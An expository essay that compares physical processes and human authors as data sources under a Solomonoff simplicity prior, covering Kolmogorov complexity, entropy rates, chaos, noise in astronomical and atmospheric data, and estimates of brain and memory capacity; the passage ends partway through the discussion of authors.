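# Physical processes and human authors as data sources under a simplicity prior

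## What would it mean for a simplicity prior to favour a source?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence with Occam's razor, which favours simpler explanations. The theory treats an explanation as a computer program that generates the observations, and shorter programs count as simpler. Before any evidence arrives, every program gets some weight, which halves with each extra bit of length. Statisticians call this initial weighting a prior, and a prior that favours short programs is a simplicity prior.

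Physical processes and human authors can both supply such a predictor with data. The law of radioactive decay takes one line: in any short interval, every atom of a given isotope has the same small chance of decaying. Yet nobody can predict exactly when a Geiger counter beside the sample will click. A novelist, who draws on a brain, a language and a lifetime of experience, is far more complicated than the decay law, but a reader can often guess the next word of the novel. The source with the shorter description therefore produces the less predictable data. Which of the two a simplicity prior favours depends on what "favour" means, and the meanings are easy to confuse because several different quantities are called complexity.

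### Programs and their lengths

The mathematics starts from a machine that Alan Turing imagined in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by fixed rules. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other such machine when given a description of it. A program is the string of bits given to the machine as input. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that programs can reproduce essentially any environment that science studies, with random bits added where quantum theory calls for chance. This is a claim about physics that no theorem guarantees.

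Fix one universal machine and call it U. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and halt:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

No valid program may be the beginning of another. This technical condition keeps the sum of 2^−length over all halting programs at or below one, so the weights can behave like probabilities.

A thousand nines in a row have a low K, because a short loop prints them. The binary digits of π also have a low K. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) shows that a fixed program can print the first n of them given n as input, and that specifying n takes about log n + 2 log log n bits (logarithms here are to base 2). For a million digits, that is about 29 bits on top of the fixed program. For a record of a million fair coin tosses, the shortest program is, with overwhelming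 probability, about as long as the record. This is because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. At most one string in 1,024 has a program that is ten bits shorter than the string itself.

No program can compute K for arbitrary strings. A search can find shorter and shorter programs, but in general nobody can prove that the shortest has been found. Gregory Chaitin showed that any given formal system has a ceiling, and that the system cannot prove any particular string's complexity to be above it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this ceiling is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. One can therefore show that a law has a short program by writing it, but can only argue that an author has none.

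If we treat a source as a computable probability distribution P over strings, it also has a complexity, K(P), which is the length of the shortest program that takes a string and calculates its probability to any desired precision. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that K(P) does not depend directly on how large the probabilities are. For example, a fair coin gives each particular sequence of a million tosses a minuscule probability, but a very short program can calculate it.

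### One prior in two forms

Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one. The rule does not supply the initial weights, and *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) describes two centuries of dispute over where they should come from. Solomonoff proposed a single universal prior. It can replace the correct prior, provided that the correct one is computable, and give results that are nearly as good.

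In its first form the universal prior is an average over sources. Each source ν gets the weight 2^−K(ν), and the probability of seeing data x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x)

where the sum runs over all computable sources (strictly, over a slightly wider class, which includes sources that a program can only approximate from below). The second form has no chancy sources in it at all. It adds up 2^−length(p) over every program p whose output begins with x, and leaves out programs that merely pad a shorter one with idle bits:

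M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p)

This is the probability that U would print x if each bit of its program were chosen by tossing a coin. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two forms agree to within a constant factor because a source that involves chance amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones, so a sum over all deterministic programs already covers it. In the second form, the programs themselves must contain the random outcomes. Any program that prints the Geiger counter's record must specify the times of the clicks, and if nothing shorter determines them, it has to list them. An ideal inductor is a predictor that uses this prior and has unlimited computing time.

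### Source, data and entropy rate

Decay follows a simple law but produces a complex record, so the complexity of a source and the complexity of its data are different quantities, and the entropy rate is a third.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) illustrates entropy with a race between eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for each of the last four, 1/64. Numbering the horses takes three bits per result. A code that gives the first four horses codewords of one, two, three and four bits, and each of the others six bits, averages two bits per result. No code that a receiver can decode unambiguously has a lower average. This minimum is the entropy, H(P) = Σ p log(1/p). For a source that keeps emitting symbols, the entropy rate is the average number of bits per symbol that remain unpredictable even to someone who knows the source completely.

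Grünwald and Vitányi show how much entropy and complexity can differ. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, but each message may be arbitrarily complex, such as a whole novel. They also quote Andrey Kolmogorov's doubt about applying probability to literature. He found the idea convincing for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but unclear for the information in a novel. Treating an author as a probability distribution is therefore a modelling decision that one could dispute, but without it an author has no entropy rate to compare with that of a physical process.

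Four toy sources show how the quantities vary. The last is a crude model of a writer with habits. It looks up its last 20 bits in a table of 2^20 (about 1,050,000) arbitrary bits, then outputs the bit listed there with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit otherwise.

| Source | K of the source | K of its first n bits, for large n | Entropy rate, per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of π | small | small, growing like log n | 0 |
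| Fair coin | small | about n | 1 |
| One random million-bit string, repeated | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000, plus a term like log n | 0 |
| Toy writer | about 1,050,000 | about 1,050,000 + 0.47n | 0.47 |

One inequality ties the three quantities together, and Grünwald and Vitányi prove it for every computable source P:

H(P) ≤ expected K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + constant

The left half of the inequality holds because shortest programs are themselves a code, and no code has an average length below the entropy. The right half holds because x can always be described by writing down the program for P and then encoding x with the code that suits P best. (If the records have a set length n, the program also needs n, which adds about K(n).) The inequality holds even for a source that always emits the same complex string. Its entropy is zero and its data are complex, but K(P) is large because the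 program for the source has to contain the string.

On the right-hand side, K(P), the description length of the source, is fixed, while the entropy of the record usually grows with every symbol. For a long record, dividing by its length therefore makes the K(P) term negligible and leaves the entropy rate. Most of the puzzle about laws and authors comes from confusing K(P) with the entropy.

The safe description is an instance of a two-part code, a description of data as a model followed by the data encoded with that model. In the version that Finzi and colleagues use, the length of the best such code is

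L(x) = min over models H of [ L(H) − log P(x | H) ]

Here H is a model and no longer an entropy. The first term counts the model bits, which describe the regularity, and the second counts the residual bits, which describe everything else. How many model bits are worth including depends on how much data there is, so a complex source can look like noise until its record is long enough. With a thousand bits from the toy writer, no sensible code would include a table of a million entries, and copying out the record would do about as well as anything. Including the full table shortens the total only when 1,050,000 + 0.47n is less than n, which happens at about two million bits.

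### What the choice of machine can change

Everything so far depends on the choice of U, and there are infinitely many universal machines. The invariance theorem limits how much this choice matters. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K on U and K on V differ by at most c bits for every string. Grünwald and Vitányi argue for this using programming languages. If there is a compiler from Java to LISP, then any Java program can be turned into a LISP program that is longer by a fixed amount, the length added by including the compiler. The same argument works in the other direction.

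The constant does not depend on the string, but it can be very large. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million coin tosses, then constructs a second machine that prints s whenever its input is the single bit 0. If the input starts with 1, the second machine deletes the 1 and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. The second machine is therefore also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than one half, while the ordinary machine gives it about 2^−1,000,000.

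The same trick works on sources. A universal machine could run the complete program for a particular novelist on the input 0, and on that machine the novelist would be simpler than the law of decay. One can rank any two fixed objects in either order by choosing a suitable universal machine, so the bare statement "physics is simpler than an author" is meaningless until one specifies which machines count. This objection is sound, and it defeats any argument that relies on a small difference in complexity, but it is much weaker against a large one. If two machines can each imitate the other using at most c extra bits, then a gap of more than 2c bits on one keeps its direction on the other. Only a very peculiar machine could reverse a gap of a billion bits, because imitation in at least one direction would take at least half a billion bits.

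To rule out peculiar machines, Rathmanner and Hutter suggest calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts. They concede that there is no such agreement, and that choosing the most natural machine as the reference would be circular. Müller tried giving more weight to machines that other machines can easily simulate, but no stable weighting of this kind exists over the set of all computers. He also argues that every attempt to remove the arbitrariness must leave at least one ambiguity, since the output strings can always be renamed. The arbitrariness therefore looks permanent, and the practical rule is to trust only differences in description length that are much larger than any reasonable translator between machines.

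That rule matters more for prior weight than for complexity, because adding a constant to the complexity K multiplies the prior weight 2^−K by a constant factor. A shift of 100 bits is negligible for a source with a complexity of a billion bits, but it changes the prior odds by a factor of about 10^30.

### What the choice of encoding can change

Compression ratios have a weakness too, because they depend on how the data was originally encoded. Grünwald and Vitányi mention that teletype used five bits per character, with an alphabet of 32 symbols, where computers often use eight. Suppose that a message of 1,000 characters needs only those 32 symbols, and that a good compressor reduces it to 2,000 bits. That is 40 per cent of the size of the teletype version but 25 per cent of the eight-bit version. The text is equally predictable in both cases, and its Kolmogorov complexity is the same up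 to the length of the short program that converts one encoding into the other.

The raw size of physical measurements also depends on the instrument. If a thermometer stores four more bits per reading and those bits hold only electrical noise, no code can remove them, and the ratio gets worse even though the weather is as regular as before. A camera with finer pixels may improve the ratio, because neighbouring pixels become more alike. Changing the instrument, unlike changing the alphabet, alters the data themselves, so their complexity can change along with the ratio.

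Compression ratios therefore would not settle which source is more predictable, even if text compressed to a fifth of its size and sensor data to a half. The comparison needs a common unit, such as unpredictable bits per second of observation, or total bits for two records matched in advance. Different units can give different answers. A camera may leave few unpredictable bits per pixel but many per second, while prose leaves a few per word but arrives slowly, so it leaves few per second. The right unit depends on whether the learner is short of storage, observing time or computation.

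### Four senses of "favour"

The question itself poses a further obstacle, because the universal prior ranks explanations of data that have already arrived and does not specify which data to collect. In Li and Vitanyi's account of Bayes' rule, a student receives data and then weighs hypotheses about them. Finzi and colleagues likewise distinguish choosing a model for a fixed dataset, which two-part codes address, from choosing a dataset for a learner with a fixed computing budget.

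The meaning of "favour" has to come from outside the prior. M(x) assigns a probability to every string of data, but the strings with the highest probability for their length are ones like a long row of zeros, and a student who chose what to read by that rule would learn next to nothing. There are four reasonable candidates for what "favour" could mean.

Favouring a source can mean giving it higher prior weight. The ideal inductor gives a source P the weight 2^−K(P) before seeing any data, so a source with a shorter program starts with more weight. Among the toy sources, the coin's weight is roughly 2^1,000,000 times the writer's. Favouring a source in this sense means judging it more likely to have produced the data.

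A simplicity prior could also favour a source in a second sense, that an ideal inductor makes fewer errors before its predictions of the unknown source converge. Rathmanner and Hutter give an upper bound on the expected total of these errors that is proportional to K(P), so the bound is again lower for sources with short programs. However, a learner might gladly accept more errors to learn something worth knowing.

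The entropy rate measures how much of a source's output stays unpredictable after the learning is over. It reverses the ranking, since the coin stays at one bit per toss while the toy writer settles at 0.47. The length of a source's program does not determine its entropy rate. For example, π and the coin both have tiny programs, but their entropy rates are 0 and 1.

Finally, a source may be worth favouring because it teaches the learner more structure that is reusable elsewhere. This sense conflicts with prior weight, since an ideal inductor can learn only a very short program from a source that has a very short program. For learners with limited computing time, Finzi and colleagues measure this structure by epiplexity, which is roughly the length of the best model the learner can use in the time available. They add that a large amount of structure does not guarantee that any of it will help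 with a particular new task. For example, the toy writer's table holds about a million bits of perfectly learnable regularity, but its entries are arbitrary, so they help predict only the toy writer.

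## How can laws with short programs produce data that are hard to compress?

A two-part code for a physical record has to contain the laws and any information in the record that the laws don't determine. The laws have a fixed length, but the rest keeps growing while the instrument runs. For a sensor that takes one reading per second, the rest becomes longer than a generous estimate of the length of all known physics in about eleven hours.

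### How long are the laws?

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, guessed at the length of a program that simulates the known laws of physics. Physicists have no single theory of everything, so he started from two theories that together cover the known phenomena. The Standard Model describes all known particles and forces except gravity, and general relativity describes gravity. The equations fit on one line, and the constants bring that to about a page. Defining the symbols takes a second page, and the underlying mathematics of numbers and sets takes a third. A working program needs more than a statement of the theory, so he allowed ten pages of C code, or about 20,000 characters, which is 160,000 bits at eight bits per character. He conjectured that the shortest program on a universal machine might be only a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits, and he called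 all of these numbers a quick guess. He thought starting from string theory would not help much, because its equations are more elegant but allow many different universes, and the program would have to specify ours.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, once gave a much lower figure, remarking in passing that the laws of physics have a complexity of about 500 bits. Readers who tried to reconstruct this figure had trouble accounting for the constants of nature. Some constants add no bits because they only reflect a choice of units. For example, a program that measures distance in light-seconds can set the speed of light to 1. But about 26 constants are dimensionless, such as the ratio of two particles' masses, and no choice of units removes them. At 20 to 30 bits each, they take up 520 to 780 bits, which is more than 500 even before the program includes any equations.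 The figure of 500 could be right only if many of the constants follow from a deeper rule that nobody has found.

The useful precision of a constant depends on the data. For a smooth model fitted to n observations, Hutter gives the standard code length as about ½ log n bits per parameter, plus a term independent of n, because the data cannot distinguish finer values. Twenty bits of precision are therefore justified only after about 10^12 observations, and thirty bits after about 10^18. With a million observations, the best code would round each constant to around ten bits.

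These estimates cover the laws that take the universe from one state to the next, but a simulation also needs an initial state. Hutter counts the initial conditions separately from the laws, along with the random outcomes and the location of the observer. Nobody knows how long a description of the universe's first moments would be. Writing one probably requires a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not have, though it would not have to list any atoms, since none existed yet. Hutter also concedes that the axioms of the combined theory are likely to be inconsistent, so his ten-page estimate is for a program that nobody could write today.

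This analysis assumes that a program can simulate physics, as Hutter does explicitly. The assumption would fail if some law had solutions that no program can approximate. Such a law would have no finite K(P), however short its equation. A constant that no program could compute exactly would be a lesser concern, because a finite record would depend only on its leading digits. Chaos is sometimes confused with uncomputability, but although a chaotic system amplifies small errors, a program can follow it from an exactly specified start by carrying enough digits.

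A 500-bit program has far more prior weight than a 160,000-bit one, but the difference matters very little for compression, because even 160,000 bits is only 20 kilobytes, less than most photographs take up.

### The price of chaos

Some data produced by short laws are easy to compress. With Newton's mechanics, we can compute a table of the planets' later positions from their positions and velocities at one moment. When the motion is regular, that table compresses to little more than the law, the starting values and the length of the table. Compression gets much harder when small differences in the starting state grow quickly.

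Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, review how physicists measure this growth. In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearly identical starts grows on average like e^(λt), where t is time and the Lyapunov exponent λ is positive. If an observer knows the start to within δ and tolerates errors up to Δ, forecasts hold for roughly

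T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

Better measurements extend a forecast only slightly, because its length grows with the logarithm of their accuracy. If errors double every day, measuring the starting state a million times more accurately adds only twenty days.

The same growth sets a price in bits. Imagine sending a trajectory to a receiver who may be wrong by at most Δ at any step. The sender transmits the law once, and then the starting state to within δ. The receiver runs the law forward until the error has grown from δ to Δ, at which point the sender transmits a correction that shrinks it back to δ. Each correction takes log(Δ/δ) bits, and one falls due every T steps on average, so the running cost is

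λ / ln 2 bits per step

Both tolerances cancel because a more accurate starting value makes the corrections rarer but also longer, so the average number of bits per step stays the same. In a system with several expanding directions, the sender has to make corrections along each one.

### One bit per step from a one-line rule

A simple rule that repeatedly replaces x, a number between 0 and 1, with 4x(1−x) shows exactly where these bits come from. Suppose an instrument records only whether x is in the left half (L) or right half (R) of the interval. If x starts at 0.3, its values are 0.3, 0.84, 0.5376, about 0.994 and so on, and the first ten give the record LRRRLLLRLR.

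Substituting x = sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1, makes the mechanism easier to see. The double-angle formula turns the rule into θ → 2θ, with the whole-number part dropped. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so each step discards the first digit of θ after the point. x is in the left half when the first two digits of θ agree and in the right half when they differ. For x = 0.3, θ is 0.00101111001… in binary, and comparing each digit with the next gives LRRRLLLRLR again.

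The record is therefore a simple re-encoding of the starting digits. If someone picks θ at random, its digits are like independent fair coin tosses, and so are the comparisons between neighbouring digits. Describing a million steps then takes about a million bits, although the rule fits on one line. All of that information was in the starting state rather than the rule, but the later digits were too far along to affect the earlier readings.

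Starting at 0.3 is different because 0.3 has a short description. A program that contains 0.3, the rule and the number of steps can print the record exactly if it calculates with enough digits. For a million steps, the program takes perhaps a few hundred bits, plus the 29 or so that specify a million. The record therefore compresses to a tiny fraction of its length, although someone who saw only the letters could easily mistake it for coin tosses.

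Starts like this are rare. Fewer than 2^1,001 numbers have descriptions of a thousand bits or less, and there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1, so a random start has zero probability of being one of them. Whether the universe itself started from a typical state or one with a short description is a question about physics that mathematics cannot settle.

### Brudno's theorem and Pesin's formula

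Brudno's theorem makes the example general. It uses the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which extends the entropy rate to deterministic systems. Divide the possible states into a finite number of cells, record which cell the system occupies at each step, and work out the entropy rate of the resulting sequence of labels. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy h is the upper limit of the rates that such divisions give. The theorem equates it with the complexity of a single trajectory:

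Kolmogorov complexity per step = h, for almost every starting point

where h is in bits. Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas (2008), in *Effective symbolic dynamics, random points, statistical behavior, complexity and entropy*, state the conditions. The rule must be continuous, and the space of states must be compact, which for ordinary sets of numbers means closed and bounded. The probabilities over states must be ergodic, meaning that the rule leaves them unchanged and that a typical long run visits each region in proportion to its probability. "Almost every" allows exceptions, such as the start at 0.3, as long as their total probability is zero.

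The theorem does not require the rule to be computable, which is surprising for a statement about program lengths. Galatolo and colleagues trace this to compactness, because a compact space has only finitely many distinguishable states at any finite precision. On spaces that are not compact, the complexity of a system's trajectories can be unrelated to its dynamics. The same researchers also replace "almost every" with a definite class of starting points. When both the rule and the probabilities are computable, the equality holds for every starting point that passes all effective statistical tests for randomness, and 0.3 fails such a test. *Brudno's theorem for Z^d (or Z^d_+) subshifts* (2015) extends the equality from sequences of symbols to arrays in any number of dimensions, the form in which cameras and simulations store data.

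For most real systems nobody can compute h from its definition, as Cecconi and colleagues point out, because the definition involves infinitely fine cells and infinitely long runs. Pesin's formula offers another route:

h = the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents

(Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits.) For any continuously differentiable map of a compact smooth space, h never exceeds the sum. This is the Margulis–Ruelle inequality, which Alvarez and Roldán give in their contribution to *Entropy, Lyapunov exponents, and rigidity of group actions* (2018). They state Pesin's equality only for maps that also have a smooth inverse, a derivative that varies in a controlled way, and preserved probabilities that are spread out like ordinary volume. *Pesin's entropy formula on attractors with continuous invariant splittings* (2026) gives a sharper condition for maps of this smoothness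 that have a positive exponent. Equality holds exactly when the probabilities form an SRB measure (after Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen), which means roughly that they are spread smoothly along the directions in which the system expands.

The rule 4x(1−x) shows why some condition is necessary. A system that starts at exactly 3/4 stays there forever, so its record is an endless row of Rs and its entropy is zero. But the Lyapunov exponent there is ln 2, because the distance between 3/4 and a nearby starting point roughly doubles at each step while it is small. This expansion adds no new information to the record because all the probability is at the single point 3/4.

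This rule sends two starting values to each result, so theorems about invertible maps do not cover it. *Entropy formula for systems with inducing schemes* (2021) proves Pesin's formula for a class of non-invertible maps and constructs others with infinite entropy for which even the inequality fails. For this rule, the binary digits give the answer without a general theorem. Typical starting values have λ = ln 2, and the record takes ln 2 / ln 2, or one bit per step.

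### Which of the hidden digits reach the record?

Molecules in a gas collide so often that their Lyapunov exponent λ is around 10^11 per second, according to Cecconi and colleagues. At λ / ln 2 bits per unit of time, describing their motion takes more than 10^11 bits per second for each expanding direction. Describing a thermometer reading doesn't require all these bits, because an average over so many molecules can stay almost constant while the individual molecules are unpredictable. Similarly, small convective motions in the atmosphere amplify errors very quickly, yet forecasts of the large-scale pattern remain useful for about ten days.

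Cecconi and colleagues simulated a small system in which the chaotic rule 4x(1−x) nudges a steady rotation with a strength of only 10^-5. The rotation is perfectly predictable on its own. Even with the nudges, forecasts of it last far longer than the few dozen steps that the formula for T suggests, given the combined system's Lyapunov exponent of about ln 2. Once the chaotic part has become unpredictable, its nudges act like weak noise, and the error in the rotation grows roughly as 10^-5 times the square root of the number of steps, so it takes about 10^10 steps to reach a size of 1. A coarse record of the rotation therefore takes few bits to store, while a record fine enough to resolve the nudges would take about one bit per step.

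The laws alone do not determine how many residual bits a record contains. Two instruments measuring the same gas can produce records whose residual bits differ in number by many orders of magnitude, and scientists often keep the record with fewer.

### Noise and quantum outcomes

For a chaotic system, smaller recording cells raise the number of bits needed to describe each step only as far as h. But Cecconi and colleagues note that a truly random process with continuous values has infinite Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, because every refinement exposes more random digits.

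Take a sensor whose errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation σ of 4 quantisation steps. (A quantisation step is the smallest difference that the sensor can record.) Suppose that the law predicts the true value perfectly. The code still has to state the error in each reading, and the entropy of that error is, to a very good approximation,

½ log(2πeσ²) = log σ + 2.05 = 4.05 bits per reading

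A better law can't reduce the number of bits needed to encode the error in each reading. At one reading per second, the encoded errors reach 160,000 bits, the length of Hutter's ten pages, in about eleven hours. If an engineer halves the quantisation step without reducing the noise, σ becomes 8 steps and each error needs more bits, 5.05 on average.

Knowing the law still saves bits, but only up to a limit. If the predictions had independent Gaussian errors of their own, with a standard deviation of 40 steps, the combined spread would be about 40.2 steps and each reading would take 7.38 bits. Perfecting the law would then save 3.33 bits per reading. If the predictions were off by only 4 steps, each reading would take 4.55 bits and perfecting the law would save half a bit. Once a theory is more accurate than the instruments that test it, improving it further barely shortens the record, even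 if the improvement is important to physicists.

Quantum theory adds residual bits even when the instrument is perfect, because it gives only probabilities for outcomes. Hutter scores such a theory with a two-part code. The model bits include the program that picks out the observations, and the residual bits are log(1/P), where P is the probability the theory gives to what the observer saw. For current physics, he expects the residual term to be huge compared with the "otherwise quite elegant theories".

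Suppose that the Geiger counter clicks ten times a second on average and that its clock divides each second into a thousand intervals. Each interval has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a click, so its entropy is about 0.081 bits. The record therefore has about 81 bits of entropy per second, or about 8 bits per click. A clock with ten times the resolution adds another 3.3 bits per click, just as a finer quantisation step adds bits to the sensor's readings.

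In some interpretations of quantum theory, every outcome happens in some branch of the universe. This removes chance, but the same bits are still needed to specify which branch the observer is in. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a more radical proposal, which Hutter discusses with some sympathy. On this view, apparent quantum randomness is pseudo-random: a small program generates it, much as repeatedly applying 4x(1−x) generates an irregular record from 0.3. Anyone who found the program could predict every quantum event and describe the data without the extra log(1/P) bits. An observer without the program would still need those bits to record the outcomes.

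Ordinary random-number generators show that the idea is at least coherent. A common type, which Cecconi and colleagues analyse, multiplies an integer by a constant N₁ and keeps the remainder after division by another constant N₂. The output behaves like noise at coarse resolution, and the deterministic rule becomes visible only at resolutions finer than about 1/N₁. A generator whose state has k bits must return to an earlier state within 2^k steps and then repeat itself. However long it runs, its output has a complexity of at most about k bits for the starting state, plus the bits needed to specify the program and the number of steps.

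A finite record may not reveal which mechanism produced its residual bits. Cecconi and colleagues compared a deterministic chaotic map with a non-chaotic map given a small random kick at every step. At scales larger than the kicks, the two were practically indistinguishable by the rate at which errors grew. This makes it hard to determine whether nature is deterministic, but it matters less for compression, because a code at that resolution needs bits for the unpredictable part in either case.

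### How much of a real measurement is noise?

Astronomers have measured the share of noise directly, because it decides how much storage and transmission their telescopes need. Pence, Seaman and White (2009), in *Lossless Astronomical Image Compression and the Effects of Noise*, tested several lossless methods, which let the user recover every bit of the original, on a large sample of images from electronic detectors. They estimated the noise from the differences between nearby pixels in patches of background sky, and found that one formula predicts the compression ratio well:

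ratio = B / (N + K)

B is the number of bits per pixel in the raw image, usually 16. N is the number of noise bits per pixel, and K (in this formula only) is the overhead a particular method adds. In their example, an image with a σ of 18 steps has about 6 noise bits per pixel, and a method with an overhead of 1 bit shrinks it by a factor of 2.3. Of the 7 bits per pixel that remain, 6 are noise. A one-megapixel image with this much noise contains about six million noise bits, nearly forty times the length of Hutter's ten-page program.

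The choice of method changes only the overhead. Pence and colleagues measured an overhead of about 1.2 bits per pixel for the Rice algorithm, which encodes the differences between neighbouring pixels, and about 0.8 for Hcompress, a slower method. On synthetic images, the general-purpose program GZIP had an overhead of 2 to 5 bits per pixel, because it treats each byte separately and cannot use the numerical difference between 16-bit pixels. The Rice algorithm reached 75 to 90 per cent of the ideal compression, depending on the noise. By their formula, noise makes up the same share of the compressed file. The real images closely followed the same relation as synthetic images made only of random numbers, which suggests that the stars and galaxies account for very little of the file.

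Their formula for the noise bits, N = log σ + 1.79, is slightly too low to serve as a theoretical limit. It treats Gaussian noise as if it were uniform noise with the same standard deviation, which has less entropy. For the sensor with a σ of 4 steps, the formula gives 3.79 bits, but the true minimum is 4.05. It still works for predicting file sizes because the measured overhead includes the difference.

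Images become harder to compress as they record more light. *Fpack and Funpack User's Guide* (2011), the manual for the compression software that Pence and colleagues used, explains that the statistical noise in a pixel grows with the square root of the number of photons detected. Bias frames, which have very low pixel values, therefore compress better than long exposures of the night sky. The table gives the figures for a 16-bit image, assuming that each detected photon raises the pixel value by one, that there is no other noise, and that the Gaussian entropy formula applies.

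| Photons per pixel | σ, in steps | Relative error | Noise bits per pixel | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 9.7 | 1.7 |

Collecting four times as much light from a star halves the relative error of the measurement and adds one incompressible bit to every pixel. The more accurate image therefore compresses worse, so a poor compression ratio is not evidence that an image contains little scientific information.

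Learned compressors can still improve on hand-designed ones. *AstroCompress* (Mandt, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 16-bit astronomical images from space and ground telescopes, and compares seven lossless compression methods, three of which use neural networks. The neural methods can exploit regularities across space, time and wavelength that hand-designed methods miss, and the results indicate that they could help observatories collect more data. Any gain must come from the predictable part of the image, because neural networks cannot compress photon noise either.

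Atmospheric data look different at first sight, because they compress far more. In *Compressing atmospheric data into its real information content*, Klöwer, Razinger and colleagues (2021) studied the output of the Copernicus Atmospheric Monitoring Service, a European system that forecasts air quality and atmospheric composition. They measured how much each binary digit of a stored number reveals about the same digit at the neighbouring grid point. They counted this shared information as real and the rest of the digit's entropy as false information. Most variables had less than 7 bits of real information per value, although each value was stored in 32 bits.

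Klöwer and colleagues then rounded the digits without real information to zero and applied an ordinary lossless compressor. Compared with 64-bit storage, the data shrank by an average factor of 6 (to about 11 bits per value) when they kept all of the real information, and by a factor of 17 (to fewer than 4 bits) when they kept 99 per cent. For water vapour, the last one per cent was spread over nine binary digits, and discarding it raised the factor from 7 to 39. These ratios are not comparable with the astronomers' ratio of 2.3, because rounding discards the residual bits instead of encoding them. The method also assumes that anything unrelated to its neighbours is worthless, and Klöwer and colleagues warn against using it where seemingly random data may contain valuable information.

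Most of these numbers came from a forecasting model, although radar measurements of rainfall over Great Britain and satellite measurements of brightness temperature compressed about as well. In principle, the forecasting program, its starting data and any random seeds determine every trailing digit of a forecast, so those digits are not instrument noise. Together, the program, data and seeds are presumably far shorter than the output. The European centre that runs the model produces 230 terabytes of data on a typical day. A compressor that has only the stored numbers can compress the trailing digits no better than the noise in a photograph of the sky.

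## How complex is a human author, and how predictable is the writing?

Hutter could estimate the length of a program for the laws of physics, but there is no comparable program for a human author. Researchers have instead estimated how much information a person's genome, brain or memory might hold. Their estimates range from about ten million bits to several hundred trillion. The estimates differ this much mostly because they measure different things, only some of which affect what the person writes.

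### Synapses and genes

The largest figure comes from synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals to one another. Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores memories in the strengths of these junctions, so the capacity depends on how finely the brain can set them. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a natural experiment in tissue from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Some output fibres made two or more contacts with the same receiving branch. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same history of activity, so learning should have given them the same strength, and any difference in their sizes reveals the imprecision of the mechanism. Smaller differences mean that a synapse has more distinguishable strengths and can hold more bits. (The "upper bound" in the title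 is a bound on the imprecision and not on the storage.)

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, take 5 bits per synapse from this work. With about 10^14 synapses in a human brain, the total is 5 × 10^14 bits, or roughly 50 terabytes. They call this a vast overestimate, since it assumes that every combination of strengths would make a working brain. But the total covers only the strengths. If any of the brain's 10^11 neurons could be at the far end of a synapse, identifying the right one would take another 37 bits per synapse. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* also distinguishes between the states that a synapse can be in and the information that a brain can use. It treats the count of states as a limit that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could reach, because a real network has to retrieve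 its memories through the firing of its neurons.

Zheng and Meister get a much lower upper limit by adding up the information that could enter the brain through the genome and the senses. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 bases, each one of four chemical letters, so at 2 bits per base it holds 6 × 10^9 bits. This is also an overestimate, because it assumes that every base independently controls some feature of the brain. Through the senses, people at their best can perceive and memorise about 10 bits per second, so someone who did nothing else for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits. The two amounts total less than 5 gigabytes, about one ten-thousandth of the synaptic figure.

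One objection is that people may absorb far more from their surroundings than they can report. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and learning this new range perfectly takes only log(180/40), or about 2 bits. This shows that a visible change in the brain can reflect very little information, but it covers only one kind of learning, and Zheng and Meister concede that people could conceivably absorb more through some unconscious route.

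Their two routes also leave out chance. Random events during growth affect the brain's wiring, so even identical twins have different brains. An exact description of one brain would have to record these accidents, but a description of an author as a probability distribution over texts can ignore any accident that leaves the writing unchanged.

### What people remember and what speakers know

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated what he called the functional information content of memory from people's performance on memory tests, rather than from the brain's hardware. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains the method. In the experiments Landauer analysed, people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then minutes or days later took tests that could detect even a vague memory, such as multiple-choice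 questions. The scores of people who had never seen the material showed how many correct answers were guesses. Dividing the information retained by the time spent studying gave about 2 bits per second for every kind of material, which adds up to somewhat more than 10^9 bits over a lifetime.

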